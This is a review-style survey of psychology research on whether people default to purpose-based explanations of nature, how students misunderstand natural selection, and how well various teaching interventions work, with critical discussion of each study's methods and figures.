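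Kelemen, Rottman and Seston (2013) recruited physicists, chemists and geologists, and used computers that limited the time for reading each statement and for answering. Hurrying people raised errors on the purpose statements by 14 percentage points and errors on the control statements by only 3. The scientists accepted about 15% of the purpose statements even without a time limit. Highly educated people accepted fewer of these statements than others did, but the scientists accepted no fewer than humanities scholars did.

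This last result is the most often repeated, and it suggests that scientific training adds little to the effect of a long education. But the test included statements that bats hunt mosquitoes to control over-population, ferns grow low to conserve humidity, and mites live on skin to remove dead cells. A physicist may know no more about ferns and mites than a historian does, but might well do better on statements about physics.

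In *Cultural influences on the teleological stance*, Rottman, Zhu and colleagues gave the task to 105 students in Beijing to see whether the pattern depends on growing up among people who talk about a creator. The students rated their belief in gods 1.8 on average on a scale from 1 to 5. When they were limited to 5.3 seconds per sentence, their errors rose by 14 points on purpose statements and 6 points on controls. Belief in gods was unrelated to how many purpose statements a student accepted, but students who knew more biology and geology accepted fewer.

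So the effect of time pressure is not confined to Western or religious people. The Chinese students accepted fewer purpose statements overall than Western students, who typically accept more than half. Rottman and colleagues use this difference to argue against the relational reading. Chinese culture is supposed to encourage thinking in relations, so if purpose answers expressed relations, Chinese students should have accepted more of them. That is a lot to infer from a comparison between countries, with translated sentences and a different time limit.

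The students in their study also took the Stroop test, a standard measure of how well people can hold back a first response. It requires them to name the colour of the ink while ignoring a printed word, such as "red" in blue letters. If adults reject purpose statements by holding back an impulse, those who do well on the test should accept fewer, but Rottman and colleagues found no relationship. They also mention an unpublished experiment of their own that failed to reproduce the effect of time pressure.

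### Comparing purpose statements with plainly false ones

In 2022, three psychologists at Macquarie University in Australia tested whether time pressure affects judgments of purpose statements in particular. Earlier researchers had found that time pressure increased errors more on purpose statements than on controls, but they had combined true and false controls. A hurried person may say "true" more often, which would produce errors on false statements and correct answers on true ones. The Macquarie researchers therefore compared purpose statements with plainly false ones, such as "Houses have doorbells in order to make dogs bark".

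The participants were 273 English speakers recruited online, none with more than an undergraduate degree. Of these, 162 had 3.2 seconds per statement, and the other 111 could take as long as they liked. After the usual exclusions, 100 people remained in each group. The table shows how many statements they judged correctly.

| Statements | No time limit | 3.2 seconds | Standardized effect |
|---|---|---|---|
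| False purposes in nature | 62% | 45% | 0.79 |
| Plainly false | 95% | 86% | 1.03 |
| True | 95% | 90% | 0.78 |

Accuracy fell about twice as far in percentage points on the purpose statements as on the plainly false ones, but the drop on the plainly false statements was larger by the standardized measure. Both results are correct because the two measures describe different aspects of the drop.

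A standardized effect divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of individual scores. On the purpose statements, some people rejected nearly all of them and others accepted most, so the spread was about 22 points. A fall of 17 points is therefore an effect of 17/22, or a little under 0.8. On the plainly false statements, nearly everyone without a time limit scored close to 100%, so the spread was only about 8 or 9 points, and a fall of roughly that size is an effect of about 1. Relative to how much people normally differ, the hurried group's errors on doorbells and dogs were more unusual than their additional errors on purposes.

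A second experiment with students showed the same pattern. Time pressure lowered accuracy from 61% to 40% on purpose statements and from 95% to 85% on plainly false ones, with standardized effects of 0.96 and 1.48. The researchers conclude that time pressure makes people accept falsehoods in general. They argue that if these errors revealed hidden beliefs, people would also have to believe that sticky notes stick because they are yellow.

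The standardized figures alone are not conclusive, because scores near 100% are hard to compare with scores near 60%. The expected drop in each score depends on how hurry causes errors. Suppose that hurried people say "true" without thinking to about one in ten of the false statements they would otherwise have rejected. Accuracy on the plainly false statements would then fall from 95% to 86%, as observed, but accuracy on the purpose statements would fall only from 62% to 56%. A natural tendency to prefer purpose explanations could account for the further fall to the observed 45%.

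Suppose instead that people judge how plausible each statement is, accept those above some threshold, and lower the threshold when hurried. Hardly anybody finds the doorbell statement nearly plausible, but many people are unsure whether trees produce oxygen for animals. A lower threshold will therefore lead people to accept many more purpose statements than absurd ones. If plausibility follows a bell curve with the same spread for both kinds of statement, a shift that takes accuracy from 95% to 86% on the plainly false statements should take it from 62% to about 40% on the purpose statements. The actual figure was 45%, so on this assumption the lower threshold is enough to explain the drop, without a special pull towards purpose.

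Neither assumption is exactly right. Hurried people also made more mistakes on *true* statements, which a greater readiness to say "true" cannot explain. Neither this experiment nor the earlier ones show which assumption is closer to the truth, because they lack a set of false statements, like the one about Sydney, that tempt people as much as the purpose statements do but contain no purpose. If time pressure raised acceptance of those by 17 points too, the speeded task would offer no evidence of a purpose default.

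Another difficulty is that researchers usually drop participants who get too many controls wrong or run out of time too often. In the first Macquarie experiment, this removed 62 of 162 hurried people but only 11 of 111 unhurried ones. In the second, it removed 76 of 125 hurried people and 6 of 125 unhurried ones. Even if the two groups were alike at first, they were no longer alike after these exclusions.

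Those who dropped out had done worse on the Cognitive Reflection Test, which consists of questions with a tempting wrong answer. For example, a runner who overtakes the person in second place is now second, not first. Low scorers tend to accept more purpose statements. Removing them mainly from the hurried group probably made that group look less drawn to purpose than it was, so the exclusions cannot explain the effect of time pressure and may have hidden part of it. But the researchers also removed everyone who got fewer than 80% of the controls right, which narrowed the spread that the standardized comparison depends on. The exact values of 1.03 and 0.79 therefore deserve less weight than the general point about comparing purpose statements with other falsehoods.

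Supporters of the default have cited the finding that people who do well on the Cognitive Reflection Test, which measures how well they resist tempting answers, accept fewer purpose statements. The Macquarie data weaken this argument. In the first experiment, scores on the test correlated at −0.41 with accepting purpose statements and at +0.41 with judging plainly false statements correctly. People who score higher seem to be better at rejecting false statements of every kind.

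Response times are more direct evidence about suppression. If people's first impulse is to accept a purpose and rejecting it takes a further step, then rejecting should take longer. Among people without a time limit, rejecting a purpose statement took 4.46 seconds on average and accepting one took 4.35, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the second experiment, rejecting was very slightly faster. The result was the same when the researchers looked only at statements that divided people about evenly. The times include reading the sentence, which could obscure a small delay, but in both experiments a further statistical test gave more support to there being no difference than to there being one.

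The Macquarie researchers leave open the possibility that people are drawn to purpose explanations. They suggest that educated adults may think of the purpose and the physical cause equally quickly, in which case hurrying them would not favour either. To test this, they propose asking people to judge whether arguments are logically valid. People are slower and less accurate when a valid argument has a conclusion they find hard to believe. If someone who denies that rocks have purposes were slowed down as though the purpose were believable, that would be evidence of an unexpressed belief.

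### Accepting a purpose without assuming an intention

Kelemen's theory traces purpose explanations to an early understanding of people and their goals. If that is right, people who see purposes everywhere might also be quick to see intentions behind accidents. Davenport and Coley (2025), in *Means to an end*, looked for this link in moral judgments. In one of their stories, a woman puts white powder in a friend's coffee. In one version she thinks the powder is sugar, but it is poison and the friend dies. In another she thinks it is poison, but it is sugar and the friend is fine. Someone who assumes that outcomes are intended would be expected to judge the accident too harshly and the failed murder too leniently.

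In Davenport and Coley's first experiment, with 157 students, a text meant to encourage purpose explanations had the opposite effect. Students who had read it accepted 4.7 of nine false purpose statements on average, compared with 5.6 for students who had read something unrelated. Davenport and Coley think the text worked as a warning because it described inappropriate uses of purpose as well as appropriate ones. Students who had read it were also less likely to judge by outcome alone, if they had time to think.

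Other results count against the link that this finding seems to support. The text did not change how well students recognised what the woman in the story had meant to do. Students who accepted more purpose statements were no more likely to judge by outcome. In a second experiment with 134 adults, answering the purpose questions first had no effect on moral judgments. Only one of four correlations between purpose and morality was significant. People who accepted more purposes were somewhat more likely to call accidental harm unacceptable. Davenport and Coley conclude that purpose thinking is unlikely to strongly influence such judgments, and that people can see an event as serving a purpose without believing that anybody intended it.

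The Alzheimer's patients, who accepted more purposes but did not mention a creator more often, point the same way.

Davenport and Coley also found that time pressure increased acceptance of purpose statements. Students who had to answer within two seconds accepted an average of 5.9 of the nine statements, and students who had to wait ten seconds accepted 4.5. This replicates the basic effect again, but they did not compare it with the effect on plainly false statements, so it does not answer the Macquarie criticism.

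### Common, but not shown to be a default

Purpose answers are common even without the speeded task. People with as much time as they wanted accepted about 38% of the false purpose statements in the first Macquarie experiment and 39% in the second. In Davenport and Coley's study, students who had to wait ten seconds before answering accepted half. Even with time to reflect, many educated adults find it acceptable to say that the Earth has a moon in order to control the tides.

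Somebody who agrees that trees produce oxygen so that animals can breathe may believe in a plan, or may only have noticed that animals breathe the oxygen. ojalehto and colleagues point out that even scientists write that the ozone layer exists to protect the Earth from ultraviolet light. Before their Chinese experiment, Rottman and colleagues decided to drop three of the thirty purpose statements on the advice of scientific experts. The 38% measures how many people accept such sentences, and it probably overstates how many believe in purposes behind the moon and the trees.

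The claim that purpose is the mind's default has much less support. The time-pressure experiments do not establish it, for the reasons the Macquarie researchers gave, and the response times and Stroop results are not what we would expect if adults were suppressing a default. The better evidence comes from young children, Romani adults with little schooling and people with Alzheimer's disease, who all choose purpose answers more often than healthy, educated adults. But these groups also know less about erosion, clouds and ponds. A default would produce this pattern, but so would a much simpler habit of choosing the most understandable answer when one does not know the right one.

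## Tests and interviews on how people understand natural selection

Many people who accept evolution misunderstand how it works. They think the members of a species gradually change to suit their surroundings, as if each green beetle on brown soil turned brown. Researchers found this by asking people how a population came to have a trait, not just what the trait is for.

### Shtulman's test

Shtulman (2006), in *Qualitative differences between naïve and scientific theories of evolution*, gave a 30-question test to 42 students at the Harvard Summer School (29 from high school and 13 from universities) and to three people with doctorates in biology. Shtulman wanted to know whether students' mistakes were unconnected or came from a single mistaken picture, the transformational view. The test had five questions on each of six topics: variation, inheritance, adaptation, domestication, the origin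 of species, and extinction. Everyone had to answer according to Darwin's theory, whether or not they believed it.

One question was about a youth basketball team that scored more points per game than it had the season before. Participants chose the explanation that most resembled Darwin's explanation of how species adapt.

| Explanation | Chosen by |
|---|---|
| More people tried out for the same number of places | 49% |
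| Each returning player grew taller over the summer | 22% |
| Anyone who plays for more than one season improves | 16% |
| The players practised harder | 13% |

If more people try out, the coach can pick better players, and the team improves because its membership changes. In the other explanations, the same players get better. The percentages include the three biologists, who all chose the try-outs. Among the students alone, about 45% did.

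Another task was about peppered moths, which became darker on average in nineteenth-century England as soot covered the countryside. Participants shaded five rows of five moths to show random samples caught every 25 years from 1800 to 1900. Someone who thinks in terms of selection might draw one dark moth among pale ones, then two, then more. Someone with the transformational view would draw rows of identical moths, each row darker than the last. About 22% of participants drew something close to the selection pattern and 47% something close to the transformational one. The remaining drawings were unclear.

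Answers earned +1 if they fitted selection, −1 if they fitted the transformational view, and 0 if they fitted both. The biologists scored between 28 and 30 out of 30, but the average for all participants was −0.5.

Under the strict scoring rule for the moths, participants lost a point whenever the darkest moth in one row was darker than the darkest in the row before. If 5% of moths were dark in 1800, a random sample of five would contain no dark moths about three times in four. A student who understood selection could therefore reasonably start with five pale moths and lose a point for adding a dark one later. This probably didn't distort the results much, because each biologist's total allows for at most one such answer.

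Shtulman then used a statistical method to group people who had answered similarly. Nineteen of the 42 students (45%) mostly gave transformational answers. Eight (19%) mostly gave selection answers and were grouped with the biologists. The remaining fifteen (36%) had mixed views. Most of them recognised the selection explanation in questions like the one about the basketball team, but they shaded the moths much as the transformational group did. Shtulman thinks they had learned two correct rules, "survival of the fittest" and "acquired traits are not inherited", and added them to their existing view that the whole species changes.

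Shtulman also found that 89% of participants leaned the same way on at least four of the six topics, and concluded that many students have a consistent theory of evolution, even if they have never put it into words. But good teaching would raise a student's score on every topic, so differences in schooling could produce the same consistency. Also, many questions counted any wrong answer as transformational. A student who guessed on the basketball question and the four others like it would choose selection 1.25 times on average, while the transformational group averaged only 0.3. Part of that gap arises because Shtulman used the same answers to form the groups, but it is large enough to suggest that these students preferred explanations in which individuals change.

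Other evidence suggests that people's ideas depend on the example. Nehm and Schonfeld (2008), in *Measuring Knowledge of Natural Selection*, tested biology students at an American university who had just finished lessons on evolution. In one class of 100, 24% included a misconception when explaining how bacteria became resistant to antibiotics, 42% when explaining how cheetahs became fast, and 66% when explaining how cave salamanders became blind. Students who made more mistakes about bacteria were hardly more likely to make mistakes about salamanders (correlation 0.10), although in a second class the correlation was 0.35. If these students had been applying one theory to everything, their mistakes should have been more closely related.

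The salamander question is also harder. One student compared the animals' eyes to the human little finger: "useless and eventually it will fall off." Darwin made a similar mistake when he attributed the loss of eyes in cave animals entirely to disuse, as *Understanding Natural Selection* points out.

### How common the misunderstanding is

The same review lists about forty studies of school pupils, university students, teachers and museum visitors, published from 1975 onwards. The table gives some of their results.

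| People tested | Share who understood natural selection |
|---|---|
| 150 first-year medical students, Australia, 1984 | 10% soundly, 41% at least partly |
| 157 second-year biology students, Spain, 1987 | 31–59% |
| 322 education students, North Carolina, 1990 | 3% "true" understanding, 43% "functional" |
| 182 first-year biology students, United States, 2007 | 3% adequately, before their course |
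| 380 museum visitors, United States, 2007 | 30% |
| 98 ninth-grade pupils, Greece, 2008–09 | 2–40%, depending on how much information the question gave |

According to the review, it is not unusual for a study to find that fewer than 10% of people have a working understanding of natural selection. But that figure depends heavily on the standard used. The education students in North Carolina did very badly by one standard and moderately well by another, and the Greek pupils did much better when the question gave them more information. The types of mistake vary less than the percentages. In study after study, people say that organisms change because they need to, or that organisms pass on traits they acquired during their lives.

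Anderson, Fisher and Norman (2002) published the Conceptual Inventory of Natural Selection, a multiple-choice test, in *Development and evaluation of the conceptual inventory of natural selection*. It has 20 questions about real cases of selection, and its wrong answers are common misconceptions. Many researchers have since used the test, which makes their studies easier to compare.

Battisti (2004), in *Prevalence of Teleological and Lamarckian Misconceptions of Natural Selection Among College Students*, analysed the Inventory answers of 1,192 students in an introductory biology course for non-majors. The four hardest topics were how a population changes, where variation comes from, which variation is heritable, and how species originate. Even students of average understanding favoured the wrong answers that organisms change because they need or want to and that they pass on acquired traits.

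The 100 biology students in Nehm and Schonfeld's first class also took the Inventory, and averaged 63%. They got 82% on the two questions about whether inherited differences affect survival, but only 40% on the two about how a population changes as a result. In the 200 answers to those last two questions, students said 54 times that mutations occur to meet the population's needs, and 46 times that animals inherit learned behaviour. Like the students with mixed views in Shtulman's study, many of these students knew that some individuals survive better than others but did not see that this is enough to change a population.

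The most lopsided result comes from *STEM and Non-STEM Misconceptions About Evolution* (Archila, Restrepo and colleagues, 2023), which used a questionnaire given over five years to 547 students in the first week of an introductory biology course at a university in Bogotá, Colombia. The students marked eleven false statements as true or false. They did well on most of them, and 95% rejected the claim that dinosaurs lived alongside early humans. But about 94.5% accepted that "evolution involves individuals changing in order to adapt to their environment."

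Archila and colleagues interpret this as invalid reasoning about purpose, but 81% of the same students rejected the statement that "evolution is something that happens to individual organisms." At least 413 of the 547 students, about three-quarters, must have given both answers. Some may have contradicted themselves. Others may have understood "individuals changing" loosely, to mean that later individuals differ from earlier ones. So 94.5% is probably too high an estimate of how many students hold the transformational view.

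The researchers compared STEM students with students of other subjects on six of the study's eleven statements and found no significant differences. On whether evolution happens to individual organisms, about 80% of STEM students and 82% of the others answered correctly. For statistical reasons, the comparison left out the other five statements, including the one about individuals changing in order to adapt.

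### Possible causes

Researchers have proposed several reasons why people misunderstand selection. One is that they look for purposes everywhere, which Kelemen calls promiscuous teleology. If this is the main cause, most mistakes should involve needs, efforts or plans, and many do. Shtulman's transformational group used phrases such as "need to" and "in order to" three times as often as the selection group. But in the five questions like the one about the basketball team, the transformational group chose deliberate effort only 1.0 times on average, compared with 1.7 for natural growth and 2.0 for automatic improvement with experience. They evidently thought that individuals change, but usually not on purpose.

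Kelemen (2011) suspects in *Teleological minds* that more people believe in intentions in nature than say so. She and her colleagues gave the Inventory to 81 undergraduates and asked how strongly they agreed with statements such as "I believe Earth is driven to preserve living things." Average agreement with that statement was 59%, and students who agreed more strongly got more Inventory questions wrong (a correlation of 0.45). Seeing nature as a protective being may lead people to expect that animals will get the traits they need. But students who know little biology might also be more willing to accept vague statements about the Earth, and the correlation is consistent with both explanations.

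Shtulman prefers to explain the mistakes by essentialism, the belief that a species has a fixed inner nature that all its members share. Children as young as four reason this way about animals, and it is often useful, since what is true of one tiger is usually true of another. But someone who thinks of a species as a single type will see differences between its members as unimportant, and so will have to explain adaptation as a change in the type. This predicts mistakes in every area where differences between individuals matter, and Shtulman found them in all six. Asked about woodpeckers whose food lay deeper than their beaks could reach, 36% of participants expected chicks to have longer beaks than their parents because the birds needed them. When arranging fossil bacteria into a family tree, 40% did not allow for lines that had died out.

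The Inventory answers support a mild version of essentialism. In 200 answers to the two questions about variation, students said only 14 times that members of a population are nearly identical, but 38 times that their differences affect only appearance and not survival. Most students know that animals of one species differ, but some don't see why the differences matter. Shtulman expected the same of people with the transformational view. Neither his test nor the Inventory measures belief in an inner nature directly. Shtulman inferred that belief from mistakes about evolution, which could have other causes.

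People may also have trouble with randomness, finding it hard to believe that random mutations can lead to something as useful as an eye. If so, they should struggle with where variation comes from but do well on what happens to it afterwards. The origin of variation was among Battisti's four hardest topics, but so was how a population changes, which people can work out without knowing anything about mutation. Trouble with randomness also doesn't easily explain why Shtulman's students with mixed views drew whole rows of moths darkening together, since they mostly understood that offspring inherit their parents' traits whether or not the traits are useful. Randomness is probably a difficulty, but not the main one.

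The psychologist Michelene Chi offers a more general explanation. In an emergent process, a large-scale pattern results from many small events, none of which is directed at producing it. When ink spreads through water, for example, each ink molecule moves at random. The ink spreads because more molecules happen to leave the crowded region than enter it, but a student may imagine that the molecules are heading for clear water. Chi (2005), in *Commonsense Conceptions of Emergent Processes*, argues that people are predisposed, perhaps from birth, to see all processes as direct rather than emergent. Her later paper, *Individualistic and collective causal knowledge structures for understanding sequential and emergent processes*, describes this as applying a way of thinking suited to sequences of events to emergent processes.

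Evolution then becomes a story about a single beetle, in which birds arrive, the beetle is in danger, and it turns brown. Someone who followed any one real beetle would not see this change.

Chi's account explains why Shtulman's students so often chose growth and automatic improvement, which involve no intention but still happen to each individual. It also predicts similar mistakes about things that have neither needs nor an inner nature. Chi points out that students have equally persistent misconceptions about heat and electricity, which essentialism about species cannot explain. But those subjects may be hard for other reasons. It would be better evidence if, among people with similar amounts of schooling, those who make this kind of mistake about beetles also tended to make it about ink.

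These explanations are compatible because they can apply to different parts of a mistake. Essentialism and Chi's account both explain why people overlook the changing mix of individuals in a population, while a habit of looking for purposes explains why they expect changes to be useful. The drawings, the basketball question and the Inventory provide strong evidence that people overlook the mix, but the evidence about why is much weaker.

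### Accepting evolution without understanding it

People can accept that evolution happened without understanding natural selection. Someone can find the evidence from fossils and similarities in DNA convincing without knowing what caused species to change. In Shtulman's study, 12 of the 19 students with the transformational view agreed that natural selection is the best explanation of how species adapt, even though they had just described it incorrectly. Conversely, one of the 11 people in the selection group denied that evolution had happened.

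Kelemen's 81 undergraduates also accepted natural selection without fully understanding it. Their average agreement that natural selection explains the origins of humans and other species was above 80%, yet they got 43% of the Inventory questions wrong. In Bogotá, 91% of students rejected the claim that there is very little evidence for evolution, but nearly all accepted that individuals change in order to adapt.

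Shtulman reports no significant relationship between understanding natural selection and accepting it, but the study had only 45 participants and could have missed one. On a scale from 1 to 5, average agreement that natural selection explains adaptation was 4.5 in the selection group and 3.6 in the transformational group, a difference that could be real or due to chance. *Understanding Natural Selection* cites several other studies that found at most a very weak relationship among students, and some that found a positive one among teachers. Acceptance is therefore a poor guide to whether a student understands the theory, though the two may be somewhat related.

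People are also poor judges of their own understanding. Shtulman's transformational group rated their understanding of natural selection at 3.4 out of 5, which is lower than the selection group's 4.5 but still above the middle of the scale. Only nine of the nineteen people in the transformational group said they had not taken a class or read a book that explained natural selection sufficiently.

### What tests and interviews can miss

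Multiple-choice tests show which answers people will accept, and these may differ from the answers they would give in their own words. Students in Nehm and Schonfeld's first class had 200 chances to choose an answer in which an organism tries, needs or wants to change genetically, and they did so 63 times. This idea appeared once in the same students' written explanations and never in 18 interviews. The related idea that organisms try, want or need to become a new species appeared 21 times in the written explanations.

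The difference has two plausible explanations. Kelemen argues that students keep their answers short because they assume the reader will understand them or because they worry about being judged. If so, multiple-choice questions reveal beliefs that students would not volunteer. But the questions may also suggest ideas that students had never considered. Small differences in wording do affect the results. Of two questions about where variation comes from, 29% of the class answered one correctly and 64% the other.

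The Inventory also has no questions about some common mistakes. For example, several students wrote that blind salamanders developed better hearing or smell to make up for their lost sight, and passed this on to their young. Students who hold both correct and incorrect ideas have to choose one answer, so the test makes them look more consistent than they are. Nehm and Schonfeld, in *The future of natural selection knowledge measurement*, consider this a serious problem because most students have mixed ideas. When Anderson, Fisher and Norman developed the test, they compared an early version with interviews of only seven students.

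Written answers, by contrast, can understate what people know, because people leave things out. When Nehm and Schonfeld asked students to define natural selection, only 10% of the first class mentioned at least three of its seven main ideas. But across all five written questions, students in that class used nearly four of the seven on average.

Shorthand is especially hard to judge. "Cheetahs became fast because they needed to catch prey" may mean that individual cheetahs sped up, or it may be a careless way of saying that faster cheetahs caught more prey and left more young. If researchers count every such phrase as an error, they will mark as wrong some of the correct accounts that Kampourakis defends. Kelemen has the opposite worry, that a short answer about needs may hide a more elaborate belief in effort or design.

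Interviewers can ask what a person means. One of Nehm and Schonfeld's students said that mosquitoes have so many young that there is a good chance of one "developing resistance" to an insecticide. In a written answer, this could mean that an insect became resistant during its life. But the student had already said that the vulnerable mosquitoes died while the others survived, and when the interviewer asked, the student explained that mosquitoes vary genetically. Interviews take time. These lasted about 25 minutes each and covered only 18 volunteers. An interviewer's questions can also prompt people to think of something new.

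Shorthand probably explains only a minority of apparent mistakes. The interviews revealed much the same misconceptions as the written answers, but many would have disappeared under questioning if they had been figures of speech. An Israeli study from 1975, listed in *Understanding Natural Selection*, found that most students who chose human-like descriptions of adaptation meant them literally. In Shtulman's moth task, participants answered by drawing, so their answers could not be verbal shorthand, and nearly half still drew the whole population darkening together.

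## Trials of ways to teach natural selection

Nehm and Schonfeld found that university students often misunderstand natural selection even right after lessons on it. Some researchers suspect that the lessons come too late, after mistaken explanations have become habits, and have tried teaching young children instead. Others have tried to correct adults' mistakes directly.

People may do better on a second test because they have seen similar questions before, so a trial needs a control group that takes the same tests without the lesson. Pupils may also repeat what they were taught without understanding it, so researchers test transfer, the ability to apply an idea to a case that the lesson didn't cover. A delayed test can show whether pupils have lost their gains a month after the lesson. The main trials all lack either a control group or a delayed test.

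### The storybook studies

Kelemen, Emmons and colleagues (2014), in *Young Children Can Be Taught Basic Natural Selection Using a Picture-Storybook Intervention*, wrote a ten-page book about pilosas, invented mammals that catch insects with their trunks. The story goes through selection step by step:

1. Some pilosas have wide trunks and others have thin ones.
2. The climate changes, and the insects move into deep, narrow tunnels.
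3. Thin trunks fit into the tunnels, so pilosas with thin trunks eat well, while many with wide trunks die.
4. The well-fed pilosas have more young.
5. The young have trunks like their parents'.
6. After several generations, nearly all pilosas have thin trunks.

The researchers avoided any wording that might suggest that the pilosas needed or wanted to change.

In the first experiment, 28 children aged five or six and 33 aged seven or eight heard the story one at a time in a quiet laboratory in Boston. Before and after it, they saw pictures of an animal population long ago and today, and answered ten questions. Five tested separate facts, such as how food affects health, and five asked the child to explain what had happened. The researchers sorted the answers into five levels:

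- Level 0: the child knows too few of the facts.
- Level 1: the child knows the facts but cannot explain the change.
- Level 2: the child explains that animals with the helpful trait survived.
- Level 3: the child adds that these animals had more young.
- Level 4: the child adds that this went on for many generations.

A child who said at any point that individual animals had changed during their lives could not reach Level 2. The table shows how many children reached Level 2 or higher.

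| Age | Before the story | Pilosas | New animal | Pilosas, 3 months later | New animal, 3 months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–6 | 11% | 54% | 43% | 43% | 43% |
| 7–8 | 42% | 90% | 79% | 87% | 87% |

The three-month follow-up figures come from the 44 children who returned. The new animals looked quite different from pilosas and lived elsewhere, but their changed traits, such as necks and beaks, all had to do with getting food. So a child could do well by learning that animals that reach the food survive, which is only part of how natural selection works.

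The story is probably responsible for most of the improvement. Nobody told the children whether their answers were right, and the first gains appeared within an hour, too soon for ordinary growth or schooling to explain. However, there was no control group, and having to explain their answers repeatedly may have helped the children.

For a second experiment with 32 other children, Kelemen and colleagues rewrote the story so that wide-trunked pilosas had fewer young in each generation instead of dying off suddenly, and added that a pilosa keeps the same kind of trunk all its life. None of the younger children could explain selection before hearing the story. Afterwards, 82% could explain it for pilosas and 51% for a new animal. All sixteen older children explained the pilosas' change by both survival and reproduction, and they did about as well with a new animal. These children did better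 than those in the first experiment, but the experimenters also asked them more follow-up questions, so the new story may not be the only reason.

The children in these experiments came mostly from white families, many of them well educated. For *Changing Minds With the Story of Adaptation*, Emmons, Smith and Kelemen (2016) read the second story to 32 children in noisier after-school programmes, where half the children were Hispanic and many spoke two languages. Both age groups learned from it, and the older children again learned much more.

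### Two stories in a classroom

In *Young Children's Near and Far Transfer of the Basic Theory*, Emmons, Lees and Kelemen (2017) taught the lesson in two classrooms at a New England public school, one with 20 kindergartners (about six years old) and one with 17 second-graders (about eight). Each class heard the pilosa story as a group. A week later they heard a second story, about animals called dormits. The dormits' food came to grow mostly on high branches, so those with longer backs could reach more of it. Each class then discussed what the two stories had in common.

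The researchers tested near transfer with new animals that had to reach food, and far transfer with animals that had to hide from predators. In one of the harder cases, the tall grass that some animals hid in became shorter, and those with short ears were then harder to see. The smaller version of the trait was better in this case, whereas longer backs were better in the dormit story.

After the second story, every second-grader could explain a new feeding trait, and 69% explained a camouflage trait at Level 3 or 4. A month later, 63% could still explain a camouflage trait at Level 2 or higher. The kindergartners learned less. After the second story, 35% could explain a new feeding trait, and a month later 47% could. But 60% of them got fewer than three of the six factual questions about camouflage right, compared with 20% for feeding. About half the kindergartners tried to explain camouflage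 by access to food, so part of what they had learned was specific to feeding.

Emmons and colleagues also found that 85% of the kindergartners and 88% of the second-graders expressed at least one misconception before the lessons. After the first story, the figures for questions about pilosas were 50% and 6%. But only 5% of kindergartners and 12% of second-graders had mentioned need, effort or purpose before the lessons. The most common mistake, made by more than 70% of each class, was to think that the animals looked different because some were older than others, although the experimenter had told them that all were fully grown.

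This fits Shtulman's view, that people overlook differences within a species, better than the view that the main obstacle is thinking in terms of purpose. It isn't decisive, because another 25% of kindergartners and 41% of second-graders said that individual animals had changed without saying why, and some of them may have thought the change happened for a purpose.

This study had no control group either. The class discussion came right after the second story, so the results do not show how much each added to the effect of the first story.

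### Teaching by analogy

Shtulman, Neal and Lindquist (2016), in *Children’s Ability to Learn Evolutionary Explanations for Biological Adaptation*, tested whether children learn natural selection as well as adults do. They recruited 96 children aged four to twelve at playgrounds in California, and 30 university students. Everyone had a ten-minute tutorial that explained two real cases, which varied between participants. One case was about turacos, African birds whose ancestors were grey. By chance, some turacos hatched with green feathers. Hawks and snakes had trouble finding them, so they lived longer and had more young, which were also green. After many years, green birds had replaced grey ones. After both cases, the experimenter asked what the two had in common and then explained the answer.

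Before and after the tutorial, participants explained how two other animals each got a trait, for example how pandas came to have thumbs when their ancestors had none. The researchers gave each answer a point for each of five principles of selection it included, for a maximum score of 10 across the two answers. They separately counted explanations that appealed to need, growth or a creator, up to 6.

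| Group | Selection, before | Selection, after | Need, growth or creator, before | Need, growth or creator, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 4–6 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Ages 7–12 | 0.4 | 3.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Adults | 2.3 | 5.3 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The older children gained almost as much as the adults. The youngest gained very little, although children of similar ages had done fairly well in the storybook experiments. Shtulman and colleagues point out that they included four-year-olds and asked one open question about each trait, while Kelemen's group used up to ten prompts. Some young children can apparently explain selection only when someone guides them through it with questions.

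The children explained traits by need, growth or a creator about as often as before. Shtulman and colleagues conclude that learning about selection doesn't automatically replace other explanations. That holds for the children, but adults referred to need half as often as before. Some references to need may not have been misunderstandings. One child said that the animals were born different, all needed something to eat with, and passed on their traits, which is compatible with selection. The questions also invited references to need, because participants were told what each trait was for before being asked where it came from.

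The tutorial had no control group or delayed test, and it provides little evidence that the analogy itself helped. Participants saw two feeding traits, two camouflage traits, or one of each. The researchers expected the mixed pair to work best, because two very different cases should make the common pattern stand out, but all three versions worked equally well. People who noticed more similarities between the cases used more principles afterwards, even allowing for their earlier scores, but quick learners would probably be better at both noticing similarities and using the principles. To find out whether comparing cases helps, some participants would have to study the same two cases without comparing them.

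An earlier experiment isolated the effect of wording. As Shtulman and colleagues describe it, Legare, Lane and Evans (2013) gave three groups of children aged five to twelve different explanations of why animals had changed. One group heard that the animals had *wanted* to change, another that they had *needed* to, and the third simply that some had lived longer and had more young. The children who heard about wanting remembered fewer of the principles than either of the other groups. The experiment tested memory rather than transfer, but it supports the decision to keep wishes out of the storybooks.

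### Counting and modelling

Simulations and similar exercises let pupils work out how a population changes instead of being told. *Following Darwin's footsteps* reports on an activity in which elementary school pupils applied mathematical modelling to real problems. Their understanding of natural selection improved significantly, but they used the idea that some individuals leave more offspring than others no more than before. This gap is serious because selection depends on unequal reproduction. The activity also taught several of the ideas that had led Darwin to his theory, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the modelling alone.

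*Investigating Biological Evolution* (Puttick, Lacy and colleagues, 2025) describes a course of twelve lessons for third-graders that combines practical work with the pilosa story. The pupils count the hairs on radish plants and graph the results before they start the story. This is a sensible response to children's habit of overlooking variation, but Puttick and colleagues do not report a trial of the lessons.

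### Challenging purpose explanations directly

If purpose thinking gets in the way of learning about selection, students less inclined to it should learn more from the same course. Barnes, Evans and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Teleological reasoning, not acceptance of evolution, impacts students’ ability to learn*, with 190 students in a university course on evolution and medicine. The students took the Conceptual Inventory of Natural Selection on the first and last days of the course, and 129 provided complete results. Those who agreed less with three purpose statements improved more. Religious belief and acceptance of evolution did not predict improvement.

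The three statements were about evolution itself. One was that evolutionary changes "arise in response to the needs of organisms", which is very close to some of the Inventory's wrong answers. Students who agreed with it may have known less about evolution. Barnes and colleagues controlled for earlier Inventory scores, but one test does not capture everything a student knows. Because the study included no statements about rocks or clouds, it cannot show whether a general tendency to see purposes slows learning.

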